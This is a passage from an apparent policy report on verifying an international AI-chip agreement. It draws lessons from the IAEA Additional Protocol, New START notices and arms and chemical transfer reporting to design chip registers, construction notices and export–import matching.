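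A correction period would remove that reason. During the first year, for example, a state could add chips without penalty if it explained where they came from and let inspectors see them immediately. An amnesty for smuggled chips would go further by forgiving deliberate acts. To attract declarations, it might have to let a Chinese company keep using such chips in a monitored data center.

South Africa's experience supports some leniency. Waldo Stumpf, who ran its Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that the government had feared that admitting to the bombs earlier would bring confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq. The government disclosed the bombs after more than a year of working with the IAEA, and the agency responded by sending experts to look at the remains of the program. If disclosure had meant punishment, the government might well have kept quiet, since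 it had already declared the uranium.

A state could hide chips during the correction period and declare them only when inspectors are close to finding them. Assad's government did much the same with its chemical weapons declaration, adding items after inspectors had noticed gaps. To discourage this, the agreement could treat a correction as voluntary only if it arrives before the verification body suspects that those chips were left out. The body could record its suspicions in dated, sealed envelopes to show later which came first. The size of the correction also matters. If a state with 2 million chips reports another 40,000, it has probably been careless, but another 400,000 would call for a much fuller explanation to the other parties.

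Voluntary corrections should remain possible after the period ends, with milder consequences than for chips that inspectors find themselves. The OPCW has moved in this direction with Syria. In 2021, its members suspended Syria's voting rights until it had settled every open question about its declaration. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the members restored those rights on July 9, 2026, because Syria had cooperated, although 19 of the 26 questions were still open. Under the original condition, the new government could have waited years for its vote because its predecessor had failed to keep records or had destroyed them.

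## The IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for wider declarations

The Additional Protocol is the main legal response to the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear program. It requires a state to declare not just its nuclear material but also the related research, buildings, factories, mines, trade and plans. An AI agreement could widen its declarations in the same way.

A committee of IAEA members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the agency's board approved it that May. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces each clause through the official records. The records omit the private bargaining, but they show which entries governments opposed and what concessions they won.

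### What a state has to declare

Article 2 of the protocol begins with research that uses no nuclear material. Engineers can take a uranium centrifuge to a very advanced stage before putting any uranium in it, so a list of nuclear material would miss this work. A state must describe all such research that it funds, authorizes or controls, and say where it takes place. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to do so, and only in three fields: enrichment, reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel) and the processing of certain radioactive waste. The duty applies to research at universities, and in a notice to researchers, CNSC (2020), Canada's nuclear regulator, lists seven areas of work that count, from uranium conversion to waste.

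The state must also supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including offices and workshops, because a secret project nearby could use a declared plant's staff, equipment and services. A site normally ends at the outer fence, but the IAEA can ask about places beyond it that seem to serve the site.

The state also declares fifteen kinds of manufacturing and related work, including making centrifuge rotor tubes and building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control. For each location, the state gives the "scale of operations" rather than exact output.

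Several entries cover material that ordinary nuclear accounting misses or has stopped tracking:

- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, with their annual production
- large stocks and shipments of ore concentrate, from ten tonnes of uranium upward
- material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards
- waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium and is due to be moved or processed

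The state reports each export of listed equipment, with the quantity, date and intended location. It confirms imports only when the IAEA asks. It also submits general plans for its nuclear industry over the next ten years, once its authorities have approved them. The IAEA can ask the state to expand on or clarify any entry, as long as the question is relevant to safeguards.

A state's first declarations are due 180 days after the protocol takes effect, and updates for the previous calendar year are due by May 15. The state must report exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter and answer a question about an import within 60 days of being asked. It must also give 180 days' notice before processing the listed waste.

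The Additional Protocol requires modest paperwork. A country with five nuclear sites would normally file 12 declarations in its first set, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). Every entry has a number, so a later entry can refer back to the one it changes. Myanmar's atomic energy office (DAE Myanmar, 2018) reduced the list of what to declare to yes-or-no questions, with a form to fill in after each yes.

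### Why the list reaches so far

Besides getting uranium, a state building a secret enrichment plant has to develop the centrifuges, make the rotor tubes, import parts and put up a building. The IAEA's staff described every step from obtaining ore to assembling a weapon, and used this "physical model" to choose which equipment states should report.

A state that hides the plant must decide how to account for each of these activities. Suppose it declares a factory that can make 10,000 rotor tubes a year, an enrichment plant with 1,000 centrifuges, and no exports. Inspectors will ask where the other tubes go. If the state understates the factory's size, the building may look too large on the site map, or a foreign supplier may have reported selling the state more machinery than a factory of the declared size could use.

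Requiring a longer list of declarations can make cheating easier to detect, because the state may have to falsify more entries. If the IAEA has a 20 percent chance of noticing any one false entry, and the state has to falsify five, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. This assumes the five chances are independent, which they won't be if one office writes all five entries and makes them agree.

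A state can also leave out the whole chain, from the laboratory to the finished plant, and its declaration will still be internally consistent. Even a long declaration can't expose such an omission by itself, but it commits the state to a detailed account, which the IAEA checks against reports of purchases, environmental samples and other information. A single unexplained order for centrifuge parts, for example, is stronger evidence of undeclared work when the state has declared that it does no centrifuge work.

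### Complementary access

The protocol gives inspectors a right to visit, called complementary access. Their grounds for a visit depend on the place:

- On a nuclear site, or anywhere else with declared nuclear material, they can check selected places for undeclared work without first having a suspicion.
- At a declared laboratory or factory without nuclear material, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.
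- Anywhere else in the country, they also need a question or an inconsistency, and they must begin with environmental samples. They can look around with radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the matter.

The IAEA normally gives the state 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons for the visit. If inspectors are already on a site for other work, they need to give only two hours' notice to enter another building there, and less in exceptional circumstances. In field trials, they got into such buildings within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. When the IAEA has a question, the state usually gets a chance to explain before the agency requests access. The state can also protect commercial or weapons secrets through "managed access", for instance by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still establish that nothing undeclared is there.

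The IAEA is not allowed to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Many governments thought it already inspected nuclear plants without asking whether each visit was useful, and they didn't want it to do the same in private workshops. The agency lost little by agreeing, because most of the new information was descriptive, and inspectors can't audit a description of a research project the way they audit a quantity of plutonium.

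An AI agreement would need both systematic and selective inspections. Inspectors should systematically count the chips in declared data halls, because a missing chip is a definite discrepancy. Selective visits would be enough to check research, equipment makers and neighboring buildings.

### What governments resisted

The committee started from a more demanding draft by the IAEA's staff. The table compares the staff's proposals with the final text.

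| Subject | IAEA staff proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | All fuel-cycle research known to the state | Three sensitive fields, with "every reasonable effort" |
| Equipment factories | Annual output and capacity | "Scale of operations" |
| Maintenance of listed equipment | Report it | Dropped |
| Tritium, beryllium and boron-10 | Report their manufacture | Dropped, but states encouraged to volunteer it |
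| Imports of listed equipment | Report them where data exist | Confirm them on request |
| Future plans | Include private plans known to the state | General plans that authorities have approved |
| Other buildings during an inspection | No notice | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases |
| Environmental sampling over wide areas | Available at once | Only after the board approves the method |

Private business was behind much of the resistance. Germany argued that companies and universities did a lot of nuclear research without a license, and that laws such as those on industrial safety didn't entitle a government to demand details of that research. The committee accepted this. Mexico warned that "every reasonable effort" could become a loophole, but the chairman insisted that it meant a very serious effort.

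Brazil called factory production figures sensitive information that a state should be able to withhold. The United States wanted them because a large gap between a state's declared production capacity and its actual production could point to undeclared nuclear work. Germany replied that orders of magnitude would be enough to reveal such a gap, and the vague final wording is close to Germany's position.

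Belgium, Algeria and other states wanted the duty to report to be subject to national law or constitutions. The IAEA's staff objected that a state could then neutralize the protocol by passing a law. Most members agreed, so a state that joins has to change its laws to fit the protocol.

Several governments, including Japan, Egypt and Brazil, wanted to admit inspectors only to resolve an inconsistency. The United States, Australia and others insisted on wider access on nuclear sites and obtained it. Egypt and Syria also asked for at least 48 hours' notice of every visit, but this was not accepted.

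The largest concession let each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept. The United States promised to apply the whole protocol except where national security was involved. Russia and China offered information related to other countries' nuclear activities, but no complementary access. The British version, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018), mostly covers work connected with states that have no nuclear weapons, and has no entry for the buildings on a site. American rules let the IAEA take environmental samples only where the government specifically authorizes it, according to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2008).

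The Additional Protocol is a poor precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China because neither has ever had to accept it in full. Their exemption had some logic, since checking for hidden weapons work makes little sense in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement, though, these two countries would have the most to declare.

### Why some states stay out

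At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. Some governments sign a protocol but delay bringing it into force. Algeria signed in February 2018, but IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists no date for its entry into force.

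The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a safeguards agreement but doesn't mention the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drafted almost 30 years after the treaty. Brazil therefore regards the protocol as voluntary and opposes making it the standard for safeguards, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. Brazil also has practical reasons to oppose this, since it closely guards the design of its uranium enrichment centrifuges and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Its 2008 defense strategy ruled out new nonproliferation commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. South Africa also considers the protocol voluntary but wants every state to join.

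The IAEA can't conclude that the 47 states without a protocol have no undeclared nuclear material. A government that applies the protocol without ratifying it can also stop at short notice. Iran stopped in February 2021, about a week after the IAEA received its letter giving notice, according to a timeline by ABC 17 News.

An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring the wider declarations in its main text. If states first joined an agreement that covered only chips, each could later refuse to declare anything more, and states with something to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

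### An AI version, line by line

The table pairs each part of the protocol with its nearest equivalent for AI compute.

| Additional Protocol | AI counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Government research without nuclear material | Government-funded research on AI chips and networking | Partly, because companies do most of this work |
| Private research in sensitive fields | Company research on chip design and chip-making tools | Partly, because it is secret and valuable |
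| Every building on a site, with a map | Every building on a data-center campus, with its use, power and cooling | Well |
| Places outside the fence that may serve the site | Nearby buildings that share its power, cooling or fiber lines | Well |
| Factories that make listed equipment | Makers of networking gear, cooling systems and transformers | Well for fast networking gear, badly for the rest |
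| Mines and ore concentrate | **No counterpart** | Silicon is too common to track |
| Exempted material | Chips in gaming computers and clusters below the threshold | Partly, because owners are so numerous |
| Waste with plutonium or enriched uranium | Retired and broken chips | Well |
| Exports of listed equipment | Exports of AI servers, fast networking gear and chip-making tools | Well |
| General ten-year plans | Approved plans for new data-center capacity | Partly, because ten years is too far ahead |
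| Clarification on request | The same | Well |
| Environmental sampling | **No counterpart** | Computing leaves no residue |

The map of the campus is probably the best item to copy. The register that Scher and colleagues propose covers clusters of AI chips, so it would omit a building that supposedly has none. Suppose a company hides 20,000 H100s in a campus building declared as a warehouse. The chips need about 20 megawatts of power and equipment to remove the same amount of heat. If the state has to list each building's use, power supply and cooling, it must either declare a warehouse with far more power and cooling than a warehouse needs or falsify several entries that inspectors can check from outside the building.

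Equipment makers are a harder case. The committee dropped beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which also have non-nuclear uses, even though Australia and others pointed out that tritium is essential to thermonuclear weapons. Chillers and transformers have far more innocent uses than tritium does. Listing them would bring the verification body too many irrelevant reports, such as those about equipment for hospitals and shopping malls. It would be better to list only specialized products, such as the fastest network switches (which route data between servers) and liquid-cooling units for very dense racks.

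The definitions should use measurable limits. The United States objected in 1997 to wording such as "designed for", because the duty to report would then depend on what an exporter believed. The protocol defines hot cells as having at least six cubic meters of space and shielding equal to half a meter of concrete. An AI list could similarly cover every switch above a given data rate, whoever buys it. Such a limit would soon be outdated, so the protocol's procedure for updating its equipment lists would be useful. The IAEA's board can amend them on the advice of an expert group open to all members, and the change binds every state with a protocol four months later, without a new ratification.

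Chip research is worth declaring because the declarations would give early warning of hardware that could make the treaty's thresholds obsolete. Research on training algorithms would be much harder to cover, since it needs only people and ordinary computers. The nuclear list has a similar boundary. In 1996 the IAEA's staff excluded theoretical and basic scientific research from what they asked states to report.

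The protocol's concession on private research would do far more damage in an AI agreement, because companies own most AI chips and do much of the research. In the nuclear case, it weakened a few peripheral entries in a tightly licensed industry. If an AI agreement asked only for "every reasonable effort" to report on the private sector, most of its entries would be optional in practice. The parties would do better to require reports from companies and follow the committee's other decision, that a state can't use its own laws as an excuse for not complying.

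The lack of an equivalent to environmental sampling for AI chips is more serious, and no treaty wording can fix it. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles that show how highly someone enriched uranium there, even years after the equipment has gone. Sampling is also the main thing inspectors may do at a place the state never declared. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors look inside undeclared buildings from the start and read the serial numbers on any chips they find.

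Inspectors of AI data centers would also need to arrive faster than nuclear inspectors do. Twenty-four hours' notice is tolerable at nuclear sites because a cleaned-out room may still hold traces of nuclear material. In 24 hours, ten teams that each took half an hour to remove an eight-chip server could clear 3,840 chips from a data center, leaving only empty racks and an oversized power supply.

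## Updates, transfer notices and early notice of construction

A baseline starts to go out of date the day a state submits it, because companies keep buying, moving and scrapping chips. An agreement can keep it current by requiring scheduled updates of the whole list, notices of single events such as a shipment, and advance notice of sites that don't hold chips yet.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state's first register is due within 120 days, and it must send updates at least every 90 days after that. It must also notify the Coalition Technical Body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. For a shipment between countries, both governments agree on the route, custody and receipt with the Technical Body, which can then compare their reports. In an emergency, an operator can move chips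 first, and the Technical Body checks the transfer afterwards.

Retired chips stay listed in every update until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. Owners can't destroy chips without oversight or sell parts from them without permission.

Article V of the draft has no rule on construction. A state would not have to mention a new data center until it wanted to move chips in, so inspectors might hear of the site only 14 days before the chips arrived.

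### How fast a register goes stale

If a stock of computing power doubles every T months, a list that is m months old covers 2^(−m/T) of the current stock and omits the rest:

share omitted = 1 − 2^(−m/T)

If the stock of AI compute doubles every 12 months, a list three months old omits 1 − 2^(−3/12), or about 16 percent, of the current stock. The stock has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate it doubles about every 7.6 months, and the same list would omit 24 percent. A more recent figure, published on November 18 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which lowers the omission to 21 percent.

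| Age of the list | Stock doubles in a year | Stock grows 2.6 times | Stock triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| One month | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Three months | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| Six months | 29% | 38% | 42% |
| One year | 50% | 62% | 67% |

Sales figures give a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December. A list that was complete at the end of September would have omitted 20 percent of the total by the end of December.

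The three-month figures are the worst case under the draft, because they apply on the last day before an update. At the two recent growth rates, the list would omit an average of 11 to 13 percent of the stock over the quarter. The omission could be larger in a boom. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and if the stock grew that fast, a three-month-old list would omit 36 percent of it. The omission might be smaller under an agreement that stopped large training runs, since companies would have less reason to buy chips.

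The date a chip enters the register matters almost as much as the interval between updates, and states should list chips from delivery rather than from when they start running. Epoch assumes that chips start running one or two quarters after their sale, so 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 may not yet have been running, and a register of working chips would have missed them. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time during 2025 from about three months to weeks, so chips in a warehouse can become a working cluster between two quarterly updates.

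Individual data centers grow in jumps. Colossus 1, in Memphis, went from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a state switched on 100,000 H100s the day after a quarterly update and ran them at half speed until the next one, the chips would perform almost 400 times the 10^24 FLOP that the draft allows for a training run. Quarterly updates are good for correcting declared inventories, but inspectors need to know about large movements of chips before they happen.

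### Notices between updates

The United States and Russia ran a system like this for missiles under START I and its successor, New START, which took effect in February 2011. Each side had 45 days to report its deployed warheads and its deployed and non-deployed missiles and launchers, and both then updated the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024). The updates described each side's forces at each base as of March 1 and September 1. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier.

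Between updates, the two governments sent each other notices. If a missile went from its base to a repair shop, its owner had to report the move within five days. Before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, the country that built it had to give the other 48 hours' warning. By February 1, 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notices, or nearly six a day.

The notices made each inspection more useful. Suppose inspectors arrive at a base in June and find one missile fewer than the March list shows. The host can say that the missile left in April, and without notices the inspectors can't check. If notices are required, the host should already have reported the move, so a missing missile with no notice is a discrepancy. The State Department gave the same reason in 2023, explaining that most notices help each side verify the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections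 (The Washington Times, 2023).

Someone from the Technical Body has to be present when chips are destroyed, because satellites can't photograph a chip being shredded. The destruction of bombers was easier to confirm. Under START I, the United States cut up B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them.

The paperwork for chips looks manageable. If factories shipped 10 million chips a year in batches of 5,000, states would file 2,000 notices, about as many as they filed in a year under New START. Many real shipments are smaller, so the number could be higher. The draft also requires approval for each shipment, which New START did not. This would make repairs difficult, because if 5 percent of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 needs about 14 replacements a day, and no operator can wait two weeks for each. The Technical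 Body could approve a stock of spares in advance and have the site report swaps by serial number every week.

### When New START reporting stopped

Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START. It had already been refusing inspections. It then also stopped sending notices, data updates and telemetry (measurements from missile test flights), according to the State Department (2025). The United States responded by withholding its own data update, telemetry, and notices on the status and location of its forces, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits.

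In its last figures, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. By January 2025, the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number (the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* has the full assessment). American intelligence could still estimate the total fairly well, but not precisely enough to show whether Russia had broken the limit.

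New START expired on February 5, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

A similar lapse would do much more damage to an AI agreement. Countries replace missiles over decades, so a three-year-old list of bases and launchers is still fairly accurate. If AI compute tripled every year, a three-year-old register would cover less than 4 percent of the current stock.

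Russia also stopped reporting without leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice for withdrawal, but that would not prevent a state from staying in and withholding its data. If other states withheld their data in return, as would be natural, both sides would know less. The Technical Body could instead refuse to approve chip transfers to any state whose update is overdue. This would hurt a country that imports its chips much more than one that makes them, and the United States or China could veto the refusal.

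### Code 3.1 and Fordow

Nuclear safeguards agreements leave many deadlines to "subsidiary arrangements", technical documents that each state negotiates with the IAEA. The agency's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) treats these arrangements as part of the legal basis for safeguards. One clause, Code 3.1, sets the deadline for a state to give the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility.

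The original Code 3.1 normally required a state to submit a facility's design 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. A state could therefore build most of an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret program, the IAEA's board adopted a modified version. A state must now send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first.

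Iran was still under the old rule in August 2002, when an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant contained no nuclear material, so Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the design. Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003. In March 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old rule because its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA answered that neither side could change a subsidiary arrangement alone.

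On September 21, 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence services had known about it for some time. Inspectors visited at the end of October and found the plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed.

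Iran said that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build at Fordow, after returning to the old rule, and that it had reported the plant earlier than that rule required. If the old rule applied, Iran did report early, since it did not start enriching there until more than two years after its letter. If the modified rule applied, the letter was about two years late even by Iran's own dates. The IAEA also had satellite images that showed construction before 2007.

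In March 2009, before Fordow became public, the IAEA's legal adviser told its board that Iran's return to the old rule was inconsistent with its obligations. But he found it hard to conclude that reporting under that rule breached the safeguards agreement itself, since the IAEA had accepted such reporting for years. Iran agreed to apply the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021.

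An AI agreement should therefore put the duty to report construction in its main text, with no older version of the rule for a state to go back to. Foreign intelligence services found Fordow, and a notice rule would not have. But a clear rule would have prevented Iran from claiming that it had reported the site early.

### Which event should trigger notice

A rule equivalent to the old Code 3.1 would require notice 180 days before the first chips arrive. A large new campus typically takes one to three years to build. On a two-year project, inspectors would receive notice when the work was three-quarters done. If a project took less than 180 days, notice would be due before work began. The company xAI, now part of SpaceX, said it turned a disused factory into the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days.

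Inspectors who first visit a site after it is finished can count its racks and measure its power supply, but they may miss a cable duct to the building next door or a second power line under the floor. If they visit during construction, they can photograph the trenches before workers fill them and compare each room with the declared plan. They can also install meters and cameras before the building contains any trade secrets.

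| Event | Usual time before the first chips arrive | Weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Years | Many plots stay empty, and buyers use shell companies |
| Grid application | Years | Developers apply in several places for one project, and a site with its own turbines may not apply at all |
| Building permit | One to two years | A converted factory may need only minor permits, and a military site none |
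| Chip order | Months to a year | The buyer may not have chosen a site yet |

None of these works alone as a trigger. Land purchases and grid applications would fill the register with data centers that never get built, while a chip order may come after the walls are up. The modified Code 3.1 suggests a better trigger, the decision to build or convert a site. A company can be vague about when it decided, so the agreement should also name outside events that count as proof of a decision, such as a signed grid contract, a main building permit, an order for large generators or a chip order for that site. Notice would be due at whichever came first.

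The state would then enter the site in the register as planned, with its expected power and opening date, and update the entry as the design changed. Cancelling a project should carry no penalty. The general ten-year plans in the Additional Protocol are too vague for this purpose. The Technical Body could enforce the rule by using its existing power over transfers to refuse chips for any site it had not known about for at least 60 days.

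Some AI sites need almost no construction, because an ordinary data center already has power and cooling and its owner can replace the servers. For these sites, the chip order would be the first useful warning. Scher and Thiergart suggest a separate registry for data centers that have no AI chips but could later hold them, perhaps those that draw more than 1 MW. There may be tens of thousands of these, too many to inspect, but just listing their addresses would take little work.

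### The commercial objection

Companies have good reasons to keep their building plans secret. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a large technology company is buying, so buyers use shell companies and code names. A competitor that knows where and when a rival will add 500 MW can bid for the same grid capacity. News of a large project can also move a listed company's share price. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body would pass companies' building plans to both the US and Chinese governments.

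One reply is that large sites don't stay secret for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its public map covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centers it rents. But a site usually becomes visible when construction starts, and a buyer most needs secrecy earlier, before it has closed the land deal. The map also omits more than half of the world's AI compute.

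The agreement could protect those early secrets by releasing the entry in stages. When a company decides to build, it would give its own government the full details. The Technical Body would at first receive only the region, the planned power and the expected opening date. It would get the address when the company bought the land or work on the site began, whichever came first. Inspectors would lose very little by waiting, because nothing would have been built there yet.

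A state could misuse the delay by adding a site to its records only after someone else had found it. To prevent this, each state could give the Technical Body a cryptographic fingerprint of the full entry on the day of the decision. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file. If the state adds random characters to the file first, nobody can work back from the code to the address. When the state later releases the entry, the Technical Body can recompute the code to confirm that the file has not changed, and the price of the land would never have to leave the country.

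## Matching export reports against import reports

When AI chips cross a border, the exporting and importing governments can each report the shipment to the verification body, which compares the two reports. This is called mirror reporting. An importing government that wants to hide 10,000 chips can leave them out of its own report, but the two reports won't match unless it also persuades the exporting government to lie.

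Comparing export and import reports works best when the two governments distrust each other. The United States has no reason to help China hide American chips, whereas two close allies might agree on a false figure. But even honest reports have often failed to match in the decades that governments have exchanged them on arms and chemicals.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, and the first reports, filed in 1993, covered transfers in 1992. Each year the UN asks every member to report, voluntarily, its exports and imports of seven kinds of weapon: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, large-caliber artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers.

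Participation in the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms peaked at 124 states in 2001, and only 48 states reported for 2017 (Wezeman 2019, *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*). It has since partly recovered, with about 70 reports for 2025 (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*).

Exporters report much more often than importers. Nine of the ten largest arms exporters reported for 2017, but only three of the ten largest importers for 2013–17 did. The UN's disarmament office estimates that the register captures over 90 percent of the world's arms trade, but mainly through exporters' reports. Of the 306 export entries for 2017, 153 named a buyer that had filed no report, so those entries could not be checked against an import report.

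Even when both sides reported, their entries seldom agreed. Wezeman found 81 export entries that should have had a counterpart in the importer's report. Only 20 did, even when figures up to 25 percent apart counted as a match. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had earlier checked 50 transfers. Five matched exactly, six had different numbers, and 39 appeared in only one of the two reports.

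### Why the reports differ

Some mismatches come from differing definitions. The United States doesn't count leased weapons as transfers because it still owns them, while the countries that receive them often do. Neither side usually reports kits that the importer assembles in its own country.

Other mismatches arise because governments date the same transfer differently. Iraq took ownership of several American F-16s in 2014, but the planes weren't flown to Iraq until 2015, so the two governments could reasonably report the transfer in different years. Governments also differ on whether to count licenses or deliveries. Britain reports a yearly average based on licenses that run for several years, so it reported exporting eight Typhoon fighters in 2014, although the manufacturer delivered 11 to Saudi Arabia that year.

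Secrecy also causes mismatches, especially for missiles. Australia listed the number of missiles or launchers it imported from the United States in 2017 as "Not declared", while the American report listed four.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to submit annual reports. This has helped less than one might expect. By late August 2026, Nijs had received 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61 percent.

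The Arms Trade Treaty permits two causes of mismatch between export and import reports. Article 13(3), reproduced in Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025), lets states report either "authorized or actual" transfers and leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. If an exporter authorizes 100 vehicles and delivers 60 that year, it can report 100 while the importer reports 60, and both comply with the treaty. Fifteen of the 50 states that published reports for 2024 said they had withheld information (Stimson Center, 2025).

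Another 22 states kept their whole reports from the public, but the other members still receive them. Matching suffers more when states withhold numbers or report only their total exports to several countries. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) found that seven states always combine at least some of their small arms data in this way.

### Chemicals: 567 mismatches in 807 transfers

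The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare how much of each listed chemical they traded with each country. The OPCW compares the declarations and records a discrepancy when two countries' figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical.

For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the thresholds. Discrepancies affected 567 of these transfers (70 percent) and involved 89 countries, according to OPCW (2025). Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar rate for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers (71 percent) had discrepancies.

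Many discrepancies between export and import reports have mundane causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) notes that "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can produce a discrepancy in both years. In one example, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, and the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but the comparison shows three discrepancies.

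Export and import reports match much more often for Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals. The exporting and importing governments both declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. Both must notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer 30 days in advance, so they have agreed on what is moving before it leaves. Schedule 2 and 3 declarations instead add up a year's trade by many companies. Tracking 29 small transfers is much easier than tracking hundreds of industrial ones, but the comparison still suggests that honest governments can produce matching reports if they report each shipment.

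A high rate of honest mismatches makes the check almost useless for finding cheating. Suppose that ten of 1,000 transfers involve cheating and that all ten produce a mismatch. If 70 percent of the honest transfers also produce a mismatch, inspectors face 703 mismatches, of which only one in 70 involves cheating. If honest transfers mismatch as rarely as Schedule 1 transfers did, they face about 44, of which more than one in five involves cheating.

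### What customs data show about chips

Ordinary trade statistics would be a poor basis for matching exports of AI chips against imports. Customs offices worldwide share a system of six-digit product codes, and no code is reserved for AI chips. A bare AI processor normally falls under 8542.31, along with the processors in phones and washing machines. A server containing AI processors usually falls under 8471.50, along with ordinary servers. A customs entry for 1,000 servers could therefore cover 8,000 AI chips or none.

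Countries add their own digits to these codes, but the extra digits differ between countries. American export filings also include an export control number that does separate advanced AI chips from ordinary ones, but the importing country's customs office has no particular reason to record it.

Trading hubs also make export and import reports harder to match. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Nvidia's invoices would therefore far exceed Singapore's imports, for the innocent reason that most of the goods were shipped elsewhere. The OPCW has similar trouble with exporters who name a transit country as the destination, and with free ports, where the local government may not know what has passed through.

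### A gap of 18,000 chips

Suppose an exporting country reports that it sent 100,000 AI chips to another country last year, and the importer reports receiving 82,000. The numbers in this example are invented, but each innocent explanation given below for the gap has a counterpart in the arms or chemical reports.

| Chips | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | They left in December and arrived in January | Carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's dated receipt |
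| 4,000 | They passed through a free port on the way to a third country | Air waybill for the second flight and the third country's import report |
| 3,500 | The importer counted 500 eight-chip servers as 500 chips | Packing list with the chips' serial numbers |
| 1,500 | The exporter counted a licensed order that the buyer later cancelled | Factory's shipping log |
| 1,000 | Small buyers did not have to report under the importer's rules | Sellers' invoices and buyers' purchase records |

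These add up to 16,000 and leave 2,000 chips unexplained. A smuggler may have diverted them on the way, in which case the carrier's records should show where the shipment was last scanned and who signed for it. The importing government may have received and hidden them, which inspectors could discover from the warehouse's receiving log or by finding the chips' serial numbers in one of that government's data centers. Or the exporter may have kept them for a secret cluster at home, so inspectors should also ask for the air waybill and check the exporter's own sites.

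Small Arms Survey warns that even transparent governments' records rarely match, and that it may be impossible to explain a particular discrepancy without bills of lading and other export documents.

The gap may also understate the number of unmatched chips, because errors can cancel out. If 6,000 chips shipped the previous December arrived in January, the importer's 82,000 includes them, and 24,000 of the year's exported chips are absent from the import report rather than 18,000.

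### Smuggled chips and export audits

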